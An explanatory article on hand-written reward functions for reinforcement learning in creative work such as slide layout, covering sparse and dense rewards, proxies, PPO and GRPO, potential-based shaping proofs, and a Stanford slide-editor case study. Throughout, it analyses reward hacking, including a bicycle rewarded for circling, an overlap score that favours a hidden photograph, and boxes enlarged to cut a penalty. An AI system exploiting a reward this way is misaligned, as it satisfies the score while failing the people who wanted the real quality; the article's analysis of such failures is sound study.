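# Hand-written reward functions for reinforcement learning in creative work

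## Why taste is hard to write as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely, without being shown the right action. In chess, the rules determine the score, since each game ends in a win, draw or loss. In mathematics or coding, a trainer can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Researchers call a known correct answer, or a reliable test of correctness, ground truth.

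Slides, melodies, game levels and stories have no such test, but training a program to make them still requires a numerical score. A common choice is a hand-written reward function, a formula that might add points for even spacing and deduct them when two elements collide or a note repeats too often. A computer can evaluate the formula many thousands of times with very little compute, and whoever wrote it can see exactly why a given slide scored badly. However, the formula may not measure anything like taste.

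### Two boxes on a slide

Take a slide drawn on a grid of squares. It holds a picture and a caption, each four squares wide and four high. The picture sits in the top left corner; the caption starts two columns to the right of it and one row lower, so that it hides six of the picture's squares. A program may move either box one square up, down, left or right. (A slide editor built at Stanford works in much this way, with four boxes.)

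Each such move is an action. The program's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on how the slide looks now. An episode is one attempt, from the untidy slide to the point where editing stops. The reward is the number the program receives after an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. The program is trained to increase the return. (Textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor a little below one; the example ignores this.) The same terms apply to other media. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024) treats the unfinished work as the situation in which the policy acts, and the next word, note or brushstroke as the action.

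The program now makes five moves, which are scored once with a dense reward and once with a sparse one. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Here it deducts one point for each square where the boxes overlap and one for each row by which their top edges differ, so the untidy slide scores −7. A sparse reward gives feedback rarely, in this case as a person's rating out of ten once editing stops.

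| Move | Shared squares | Rows out of line | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Caption right | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 2. Caption right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Caption down | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4. Caption up | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Caption up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Return | | | −8 | 7 |

The two returns are on different scales, so comparing −8 with 7 is meaningless. Move 3 was a mistake, and the dense reward drops at that move. The sparse reward gives a single 7 for all five moves, including the mistake, so training can separate good moves from bad only by comparing many episodes to find which moves tend to precede high ratings.

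That is one of two problems that *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) attributes to sparse rewards. The other is that a program takes longer to find any reward. Suppose the rater is strict and rewards only a slide with no overlap and level top edges. The shortest route takes three moves, two to shift the caption right and one to move either the caption up or the picture down. Six of the 512 possible three-move sequences do this, so a program that moves at random succeeds about once in 85 tries of that length. A slide with two boxes is an easy case. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes a standard test, a chain of states with two actions at each, in which a wrong action ends the episode and only the last state gives a reward. If the chain needs ten correct choices, random play reaches the end once in 1,024 episodes; if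 it needs twenty, about once in a million. Until then every episode earns zero reward, and the search amounts to a random walk, as *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) puts it.

How much this matters depends on how well the policy performs at the start. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to draw solutions to puzzles. On FlowFree, where the player joins coloured dots with paths that fill a grid, the model began with a 2.4% success rate. A yes-or-no reward left it at 2.5% after 1,000 training steps. A weighted sum of four partial measures, such as whether the given dots were still in place (weight 0.35) and whether regions of one colour held together (0.30), raised it to 7.9%. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, the yes-or-no reward raised success to 72.9%,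 and partial credit raised it to 72.2%. The model receives partial credit only when the video is complete, so this reward is dense in a looser sense than the slide formula. It distinguishes near misses from total failures but doesn't score individual steps. The experiment is evidence about how informative a reward has to be, but because puzzles have right answers, it doesn't show what a reward for taste should contain.

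A dense reward requires somebody to decide what each intermediate state is worth. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared two rewards that both gave a value to every state, and one trained the program much more slowly than the other. The faster one kept all its intermediate rewards negative, so that collecting them could never seem better than reaching the goal. Sutton and Barto advise in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. A formula that rewards moving a caption clear of a picture already partly specifies how. Potential-based shaping, one form of bonus for progress, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't correct a main reward that measures the wrong thing.

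### What "no ground truth" can mean

Three different conditions go by this name, and they cause different trouble for a formula.

Some creative tasks have many good answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, separates visual training tasks that replicate a given design from open-ended design tasks. Trainers can compare a replica with its target, but the report holds that the variety of valid solutions in open-ended design makes aesthetic quality hard to capture through fixed rules alone. Under the two-box formula, for example, a caption below the picture would lose four points because its top edge would sit four rows lower, even though it would work perfectly well.

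People also disagree about the same finished work. In *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants eight drawings of the same network, for 11,531 networks in all, and asked only which drawing they liked most. Two people picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% for random choice. The choice was unanimous for only about 5% of the networks. Some of this disagreement is not about taste, because several of the drawing programs produce near-identical pictures. Counting those as one raises agreement to 51%. Tastes overlap, but not enough for one ranking to suit everybody. The usual measurable criteria don't reliably predict which drawing people prefer either. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, people choosing between two drawings took the one with fewer crossing lines 65% of the time.

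In *Creativity and Machine Learning*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) count more than a hundred definitions of creativity and find no consensus. They adopt Margaret Boden's, which requires ideas or artefacts to be "new, surprising and valuable". Newness and surprise depend on what an audience has met before, so a reward function computed from the work alone cannot measure either.

Some work can also be judged only as a finished whole. A dissonant chord may be a mistake or the best moment in the piece, depending on the next bar. *Through the PRISM* (2026) has a model score posters and flyers on coherence, readability, contrast, alignment and overlap. A program could recompute overlap after every move of a box. Coherence, or how well the whole layout fits its theme and purpose, makes little sense for a half-built poster. A reward that measures it accurately therefore has to be sparse, and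 sparse rewards are slow to learn from. This is a large part of why designers score spacing and collisions, which a program can measure at once, even when they know these are not what they want.

### From proxy to reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality someone actually wants. The usual proxies are sensible. For example, *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) computes five from the rendered slide, each on a scale from 0 to 1: aspect ratio, whitespace, collisions between elements, visual balance and font readability. Unreadable text is enough to make a slide bad, but a slide can pass all five checks and still be dull or about the wrong thing. Similarly, a melody that repeats one note forty times is poor, but avoiding repetition is not enough to make a melody good.

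People who evaluate layouts already ask whether a layout is acceptable separately from which of several competing layouts is best. *Composition-aware Graphic Layout GAN for Visual-textual Presentation Designs* (2022) put both questions to five professional and twenty novice designers. Rules on overlap and alignment mostly measure acceptability, and they measure it only roughly. *Can GPTs Evaluate Graphic Design Based on Design Principles?* (2024) counts a generous share of white space as a merit but an overly large empty region as a fault, so adding empty space improves a layout up to a point and then makes it worse.

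Training improves what the reward measures. *GDB-Reward* (2026) used a set of design measures as the reward for a model that writes prompts for an image generator. The resulting designs followed the specification more closely, for instance in their colours, but were not consistently more pleasing to look at. This outcome was mild, since the measured scores rose and nothing got worse.

Reward hacking happens when the reward rises but the quality it stands for does not. A common overlap score for layouts averages IoU (intersection over union) over all pairs of elements, where IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a slide has five photographs and five captions, and each caption covers the bottom quarter of its photograph, as in a magazine. Of the 45 pairs of elements, five have an IoU of 0.25 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.028. A second slide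 has the same elements, with every caption clear of the photographs but one photograph exactly on top of another of the same size. One pair now has an IoU of 1, and the average falls to 0.022. A policy penalized in proportion to this score does better with the second slide, even though one photograph is completely hidden. *ReLayout* (2025) points out this problem with the averaged score and treats a layout with one badly covered pair as a failure, even if the rest is clean.

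*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if two policies exist such that the first has the higher return under the proxy and the second has the higher return under the true reward. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic gets more reward than one that cleans the other two rooms. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of a reward function if everything left out matters less in total than any one thing kept in, which is a hard condition to meet for a slide.

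Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all policies that choose actions by probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward gives every policy the same score. This shows that the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, and they call their own definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which is whether the optimised policy earns less true reward than an ordinary baseline policy. Under either definition, someone has to measure quality without the formula, which in creative work generally means having a person or a model rate finished outputs.

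### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the policy determines which differences in score have any effect. Most recent work uses one of two algorithms.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, usually supplies the expectation. PPO then makes the better-than-expected actions more likely and the others less likely, and it removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. It does this by maximising the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is the permitted fraction, often 0.2.

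GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If four versions of a slide score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −2, 0, 0 and +2, which GRPO then usually divides by the spread of the group's scores. If all four versions score zero, all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is why training with the yes-or-no reward stalled on FlowFree. *AesCode* (2026), which trained models to write code for visual designs, deals with this by filtering prompts. It generated eight attempts at each prompt, discarded the prompts that the model nearly always solved or always failed, and kept 7,408 in between.

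Both algorithms commonly use a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from the model at the start of training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The penalty preserves some of what the starting model learned from real examples about what plausible work looks like. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, their video model could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic checker, though they show this with an example and do not count how often it happened. Because the penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction, a heavy one also slows real improvement.

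### Where the number can come from

The score can come from hand-written rules or from a learned scorer. Rules compute it from measurable properties, and many papers call the result a verifiable reward. The term is accurate in the sense that anyone can recompute the score, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the work's quality has been verified. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* uses rules partly to avoid the instability of learned scorers.

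A learned reward model is a network trained on judgements to predict a score. In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how creative images were in geometry, material and texture. They found that large vision-language models, which read images as well as text, agreed well with those ratings, so they used labels from such models to train the scorer. With this approach nobody has to define creativity, but the scorer reflects the opinions in its training data, and Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that it may fail on outputs unlike that data. Training a policy to maximise the score is likely to produce such outputs.

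A judge can also rate each output directly during training, without an intermediate network. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) does this for web pages. Separate model-driven agents score whether the code runs, how the page looks and how it responds to use, and the combined score is the reward for GRPO. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a right answer, but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Judging can be inexpensive. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps on a small instruction-following task cost about $12 in judging fees. Its rubric scores can be inspected, but no program can confirm them as it can confirm that two boxes overlap.

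A policy trained on a hand-written reward can fail because the formula is poor, but also because the model was too weak to begin with, its input does not contain what the user wants, or training was too short. Replacing the formula with a learned score or a judge may therefore not help. The course of training gives a first clue to the cause. If the reward climbs while judges' ratings stay flat or fall, the formula measures the wrong thing. If the reward hardly moves, the formula may still rank finished slides quite well but give the policy too little to learn from, or the fault may lie outside the reward. Telling these causes apart reliably takes an experiment that changes only the reward and keeps the model, the data and the training budget fixed.

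## A bicycle that rode in circles, and the rule for safe progress bonuses

In the late 1990s two physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) reports that the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. Across 40 training runs, the program fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

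Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the program a destination. The penalty for falling gave no information about where to go, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

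Circling can earn more than riding to the goal if the bicycle gains points for moving closer but loses none for moving away. Suppose the reward is one point for each metre closer and the goal is a kilometre away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle comes about 60 metres closer during half of each lap, which earns 60 points, and moves the same distance away during the other half at no penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the attempt. The circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap, if later rewards count as much as early ones.

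Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses one point for every step and earns a bonus of three for each step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. The agent can always earn another point by repeating the pair before it collects the prize, so the best policy never reaches the goal, however large the prize is.

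### The rule and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and proposed one that avoids them:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. Φ(s), the potential, is a number the designer gives each state to roughly indicate how promising it is. γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which training multiplies a reward for each step into the future. Training uses the main reward plus F. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, riding 60 metres closer would earn 60 points and riding 60 metres farther away would lose 60.

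The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes only addition. Take an episode of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each bonus counts for less the later it comes, so together the three bonuses add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

to the return. The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The two terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode of any length N:

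return with bonuses = return without bonuses + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all the states in between cancel out. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, which no policy can influence. The remaining term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero if the last state has a potential of zero. In an endless episode, it approaches zero if γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds. In either case, the bonuses lower the return of every episode from a given start by the same amount. A policy that beat another by three points on average without the bonuses still beats it by three points with them, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the best policy remains the best.

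The same result holds at each decision. Klassen explains that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

Ng and colleagues also prove that other bonuses may make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. The same is true of any other change to the main reward except multiplying it by a positive number. Some other bonuses can still be safe in particular cases, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies. For a designer who can't analyse the task in such detail, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to be safe.

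### A layout that gets worse and then better

Suppose a program scores a slide's layout between 0 and 1, and a progress bonus counts only increases in that score. The policy moves a caption over the edge of a picture and back again, and the score goes from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.6. The bonus is 0 for the first move and 0.2 for the second, although the slide ends up exactly as it was. Repeating this 50 times in an episode of 100 moves yields a total bonus of 10, whereas improving the slide to a perfect score of 1 would yield 0.4.

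If the layout score is the potential and γ = 1, the bonus is −0.2 for the first move and +0.2 for the second, so the loop's total bonus is zero.

With γ = 0.9, the bonus is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.24 for the first move and 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 for the second, which discounting reduces to 0.126. One loop therefore adds up to −0.114. Leaving the slide alone also gives a negative bonus, 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06 at every step. Over an endless episode, looping and idling both add up to −0.6, which is minus the potential of the first state, as follows from the proof.

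Designers often leave γ out of the bonus and use the change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the training algorithm still discounts future rewards. That bonus equals the potential-based one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so it includes a small extra reward at every step for having a high-scoring layout. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward is 1% of the score. This distortion is mild and perhaps welcome, but it does change what the policy learns to do.

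Limits on the size of the bonus can do more damage. Suppose a designer caps every bonus and every deduction at 0.1. A careless move that takes the score from 0.6 to 0.4 now costs 0.1, and two careful moves of 0.1 each bring back 0.2, so the loop makes a profit again. (The Stanford slide editor has clipped progress terms, and some generators of game levels earn their reward from changes in quality, so the cancellation is worth checking in both.)

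### The last state, and other conditions

Creative programs usually work in episodes of limited length, for instance 50 edits to a slide. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) can then change which policy scores best. Grześ gives an example in which a policy chooses between two endings, one worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 points with a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for the worthless ending and 109 for the good one. The worthless ending gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1.

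Long episodes reduce the problem but don't remove it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that cutting an episode off at a fixed length biases the shaped return towards final states with high potential. With γ = 0.99, about 60% of the final state's potential remains in the return after 50 steps, and less than 1% after 500.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential of an episode's last state to zero, whatever that state is. In an episode of fixed length, this applies to the state in which the episode stops. The same state keeps its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode. Grześ had earlier proposed removing the bonus from the final step instead, but this does not work because a misleading difference in potential can then occur one step earlier.

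With this correction, the bonuses no longer depend on the final layout's score. If the layout scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8, where the episode ends, the three bonuses are −0.2, +0.2 and −0.6. The bonuses are the same if the last move wrecks the slide and the score falls to 0.2. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when a task rewards only reaching a goal, all episodes that miss the goal therefore have the same return, including near misses. Its own method keeps the final potentials.

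In GRPO, a bonus that satisfies the theorem has no effect on training if each output's score is the sum of its rewards. The bonus changes every score in a prompt's group by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes that amount. Such a bonus can help only an algorithm that uses the rewards of individual steps.

A designer may also deliberately leave the final potential in place. With γ = 1, the bonuses then add up to the last layout's score minus the first one's. This is a sensible reward, since it amounts to a sparse reward for the finished slide, spread over the steps, and loops still earn nothing. But the bonuses are then part of the main reward, and the theorem doesn't show that the layout score should be included in it.

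The guarantee also requires that, without discounting, every policy eventually reaches an end state, which a limit on the number of moves ensures. If the potential changes during training, the number subtracted on leaving a state must equal the number added on arriving there, or the terms no longer cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an extension of the theorem to changing potentials, because its method keeps improving the potential throughout training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of twelve families of methods, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats such guarantees as conditional in modern training systems. Many of these systems reuse stored experience or rescale rewards during training, and a stored bonus may come from an outdated potential.

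### Shaping and learning speed

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged is useful only if training finds that policy sooner, and how much it helps depends on the potential. The ideal Φ(s) is V*(s), the highest return that any policy can expect from s onwards. The shaped reward of an action, averaged over chance, then equals its advantage under the best policy. This is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so a mistake shows up in the reward immediately rather than at the end of the episode. The designer doesn't know V* in advance but can try to approximate it. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the estimated number of steps still needed, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

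In creative work, then, a good potential should predict how well the piece can turn out, which may differ from how good it looks now. Suppose a caption has to cross a picture to reach empty space. The layout score falls as soon as the two overlap, so a potential based on that score penalizes the first steps of a good plan. V* would not fall, because the better layout is getting closer. The theorem still guarantees that the plan is worthwhile over the whole episode, but a policy that has never completed it has only the early penalties to learn from.

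Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, a learner that uses the potential as its initial estimates makes the same updates as one that starts without it and receives the shaping bonuses. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start if the potential is good, but a poor potential acts like bad initial estimates, which the learner needs experience to correct.

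Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, try to calculate how much such prior knowledge helps. They assume that the designer has a rough guess of V* for every state and that the true value is at most β times the guess. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, starts from a standard method that adds a bonus for trying rarely used actions. It shrinks that bonus in states with a low guess and caps each state's estimated value at β times the guess. If the guess for some state is 2 and β is 1.5, no route from that state can be worth more than 3. Once the learner has found another route worth 5, it doesn't need to explore there.

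In their illustration, the learner starts in the middle of a maze. Without a hint it has to search nearly all of the maze, while a good guess rules out the half that leads away from the goal. Their main result concerns regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Roughly, regret is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the quality of the guess and grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The second is what the standard method would lose if the only states were those not ruled out by the guess, and it grows with the square root of the number of attempts. A hundred times as many attempts makes the second part ten times larger, so over a long run most of the saving comes from having fewer states to explore.

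This is good evidence that a hint can shorten the search, but it doesn't show that a particular progress bonus will speed up PPO on a slide. The proof covers a finite set of states and an algorithm that explores them systematically, and the guess steers that exploration instead of just adding to the reward. Gupta and colleagues also remark that practitioners rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping. Most write heuristic rewards and accept the risk that these will change the best policy.

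### Faults in the main reward

Under the theorem, adding the bonus doesn't change which policy is best for the main reward, whatever that reward is. In creative work, the main reward is usually a proxy. The averaged overlap score discussed earlier was 0.022 for the slide with the hidden photograph and 0.028 for the one with captions over its photographs. If the main reward is minus this score for the finished slide, the slide with the hidden photograph earns 0.006 more. Even a potential-based bonus whose potential measures taste perfectly would not change this. If both attempts start from the same untidy slide and the potential of the last state is set to zero, the bonus changes both returns by the same amount, and the slide with the hidden photograph still earns 0.006 more.

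*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this fact. A model that reads images supplies the potential, and its errors cannot change which policies are optimal. But what it gets right cannot change them either, so taste has to be part of the main reward to affect the outcome.

To be a useful and unhackable proxy, the main reward would have to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, not just resemble it. Skalse and colleagues proved this for policies that choose their actions by probabilities, which include language models and most other generators. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, and so does adding a potential-based bonus under the right conditions.

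This follows from the geometry of a policy's expected return, which is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action times how often the policy takes it in that state (with later visits discounted). We can therefore picture each reward function as a direction in which policies improve. Because probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, two reward functions that point in different directions always allow some small change that improves a policy under one and worsens it under the other. Such changes exist even among policies that already score close to the maximum.

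The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all those that always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that at least one unhackable proxy then exists that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still distinguishes between some of them. Such a proxy can treat two unequal policies as equal but can never reverse their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

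Their cleaning robot example shows that a small change in the rooms' values can make a safe proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each clean room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above a clean kitchen. A slide formula that deducts one point per collision is hackable in the same way if one hidden headline matters more than two slightly covered decorations.

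All this concerns what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition also counts harmless cases, in which a complicated policy that training would never find is good but scores badly. *Correlated Proxies* uses a weaker test that compares the optimised policy with an ordinary baseline, which leaves more room for practical methods. Under that test, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) can prove that its repaired reward functions are not hackable.

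Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others that trained policies on deliberately imperfect hand-written rewards and found hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe a common pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A designer who checks the slides only early in training, while both rewards are still rising, could easily conclude that the formula works. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, for example with a KL penalty.

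## A slide editor that never learned to edit

In 2026 two Stanford students, Ryan Le and Elijah Song, trained a program to arrange slides to suit a particular user. Its reward included progress bonuses that counted gains and ignored losses. The program never learned the task, and Le and Song concluded that the reward was the main obstacle.

Le and Song's report, *Personalizing Slide Layouts*, is listed in Stanford University's *cs224r final projects* as a custom project for a reinforcement learning class. The slides are synthetic, with four boxes each, and the report mentions only one random seed, so the results don't show how often such training fails. However, Le and Song give every coefficient in the formula except the size of one penalty, and they describe what went wrong, which is enough to check whether the formula could have caused the failures.

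### A user's taste as four boxes

Each simulated user's taste is a single random layout, with a position and a size for each of two images and two text boxes. Le and Song make ten example slides for each user by slightly shifting and resizing these boxes. The program receives the examples and a new slide with its boxes in the wrong places, and should move each box to where the user would put it.

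The trainer knows exactly where every box belongs and can measure how far off it is, so the difficulty of putting taste into numbers can't explain a failure. The fault must lie in the reward formula, the training, or the information the program receives.

In the first version of the task, positions and sizes are fractions of the slide's width and height. At each step, the program can shift one box sideways or vertically, or change its width or height, by 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02 in either direction, or leave it unchanged. An attempt lasts 100 steps and cycles through the boxes, so each gets 25 edits. (Le and Song write at one point that the policy selects the box, but the network they describe has outputs only for the kind and size of the edit.) The network reads the ten examples and then the current slide. It also receives a target for each box, estimated from the examples. Le and Song trained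 it with PPO for 10,000 attempts, or a million edits.

### The reward for one edit

After every edit the program receives a reward made up of five terms, and at the end of the attempt it receives a bonus.

| Term | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | Average closeness of the four boxes to their targets, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Overlap penalty | Shared area of two boxes divided by the area of the smaller one, added up over all six pairs | −0.6 |
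| Slide progress bonus | Rise in the alignment score since the previous step, with a fall counting as 0 | 0.1 |
| Box progress bonus | The same for the edited box alone | 0.4 |
| Over-alignment penalty | A deduction for editing a box that already scores above 0.85 | Not stated |
| Final bonus | A fixed amount at the end of the attempt | 0.5 |

The alignment score of a single box is

max(0, 1 − p/0.35) × max(0, 1 − q/0.4)

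where p is the distance from the box's centre to the centre of its target and q is the difference in size, with width and height combined. A box of the right size scores 0.85 when it is about 0.05 from its target, a twentieth of the slide's width.

Suppose a caption of the right size sits 0.17 to the left of its target and moves 0.1 towards it. Its score rises from 0.51 to 0.80. If the other three boxes score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the slide's score rises from 0.43 to 0.50. Suppose also that one pair of boxes overlaps by a quarter of the smaller box, before and after the move. The reward is then

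0.50 − 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.47

If the caption had not moved, the reward would have been 0.28. Most of the difference is a one-off progress bonus of 0.12. The remaining 0.07 comes from the higher alignment score, and the program receives it again at every later step while the caption stays in its new position.

Le and Song attach no condition to the final bonus. If every attempt receives it, it adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change which policy is best.

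### How the versions failed

Le and Song revised the reward several times. Their first version was the negative distance between each box's coordinates and those of its target, and training did not converge. After they added the overlap penalty and the progress terms, the boxes grew as large as they could and often covered the entire slide. When they then added a term for covering certain zones of the slide, the boxes piled up on one another, and the program moved only one or two of them. They also mention all-or-nothing multipliers but don't say when they used them or what happened.

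They give no formula for the zone term. If it gave credit for covering a target area with any box, one or two boxes could earn much of that credit, but this is a guess. It is also unclear which version produced the oversized boxes. The caption to the picture of these boxes mentions only an overlap penalty and progress terms, so the alignment score may not yet have replaced the plain distance, and the coefficients may have differed.

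Most people design rewards by this kind of revision. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a small grid game in which the agent must drink before it can eat. Only 47% ended with one whose best policy solved the game even when food and water were as far apart as possible. Most participants had judged how good each situation looked, and few considered the total reward over an episode. One participant's reward function made it optimal for the agent to stand by the water and drink forever.

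### What the formula rewards

Such totals are easy to calculate for the slide editor. Le and Song did not publish the calculations below, which use the terms and coefficients from their paper and ignore discounting.

A box gets an alignment score of zero when its centre is more than 0.35 from the target's. Moving it from 0.5 away to 0.4 therefore earns no points for alignment or progress. A second move of 0.1 brings it to 0.3 and earns the first points, but any smaller second move leaves the score at zero. A policy that edits at random picks from four kinds of edit and seven sizes, so it makes both moves on the box's next two turns about once in 784 tries.

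How much this matters depends on where the boxes start, which Le and Song do not describe. If a 0.3 by 0.3 box and its target are each placed uniformly at random on the slide, their centres are more than 0.35 apart 52% of the time. In the methods section, targets are estimated from the examples, but the appendix refers to "fixed corner targets". If that means targets in the four corners of the slide, a box of this size in the middle is 0.49 from all of them and scores zero for each.

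The score also multiplies its two factors, so resizing a box that is out of range earns nothing, and a box whose size is off by more than 0.4 scores zero even in the right place. A reward that looks dense may therefore give no information about alignment for much of an attempt. Training on the earliest version did not converge either, but this defect cannot explain that failure, because the earliest version used the plain distance, which changes with every move however far away the box is.

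The overlap penalty has a different weakness. It divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box, so enlarging that box can lower the penalty without reducing the overlap. Suppose a caption 0.2 wide and 0.2 high has its left half on top of a larger picture, for a penalty of 0.3 per step. If the caption grows to the right until it is 0.4 wide, it hides just as much of the picture, but the overlap is now a quarter of the caption instead of half, and the penalty falls to 0.15. A collision count like the one in *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* would not change as the caption grew, but it would also not reward reducing an overlap without removing it.

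If the caption is already in place, growing it makes its width wrong by 0.2 and shifts its centre by 0.1. Its own score drops from 1 to 0.36 and the slide's score drops by 0.16, slightly more than the 0.15 that the program gains from a lower overlap penalty. A caption that is out of range has no alignment score to lose, so growing it lowers the penalty without any offsetting loss. Even then, moving the caption 0.1 to the right is a better edit, because it removes the overlap with the picture entirely and cuts the penalty by 0.3 in a single step.

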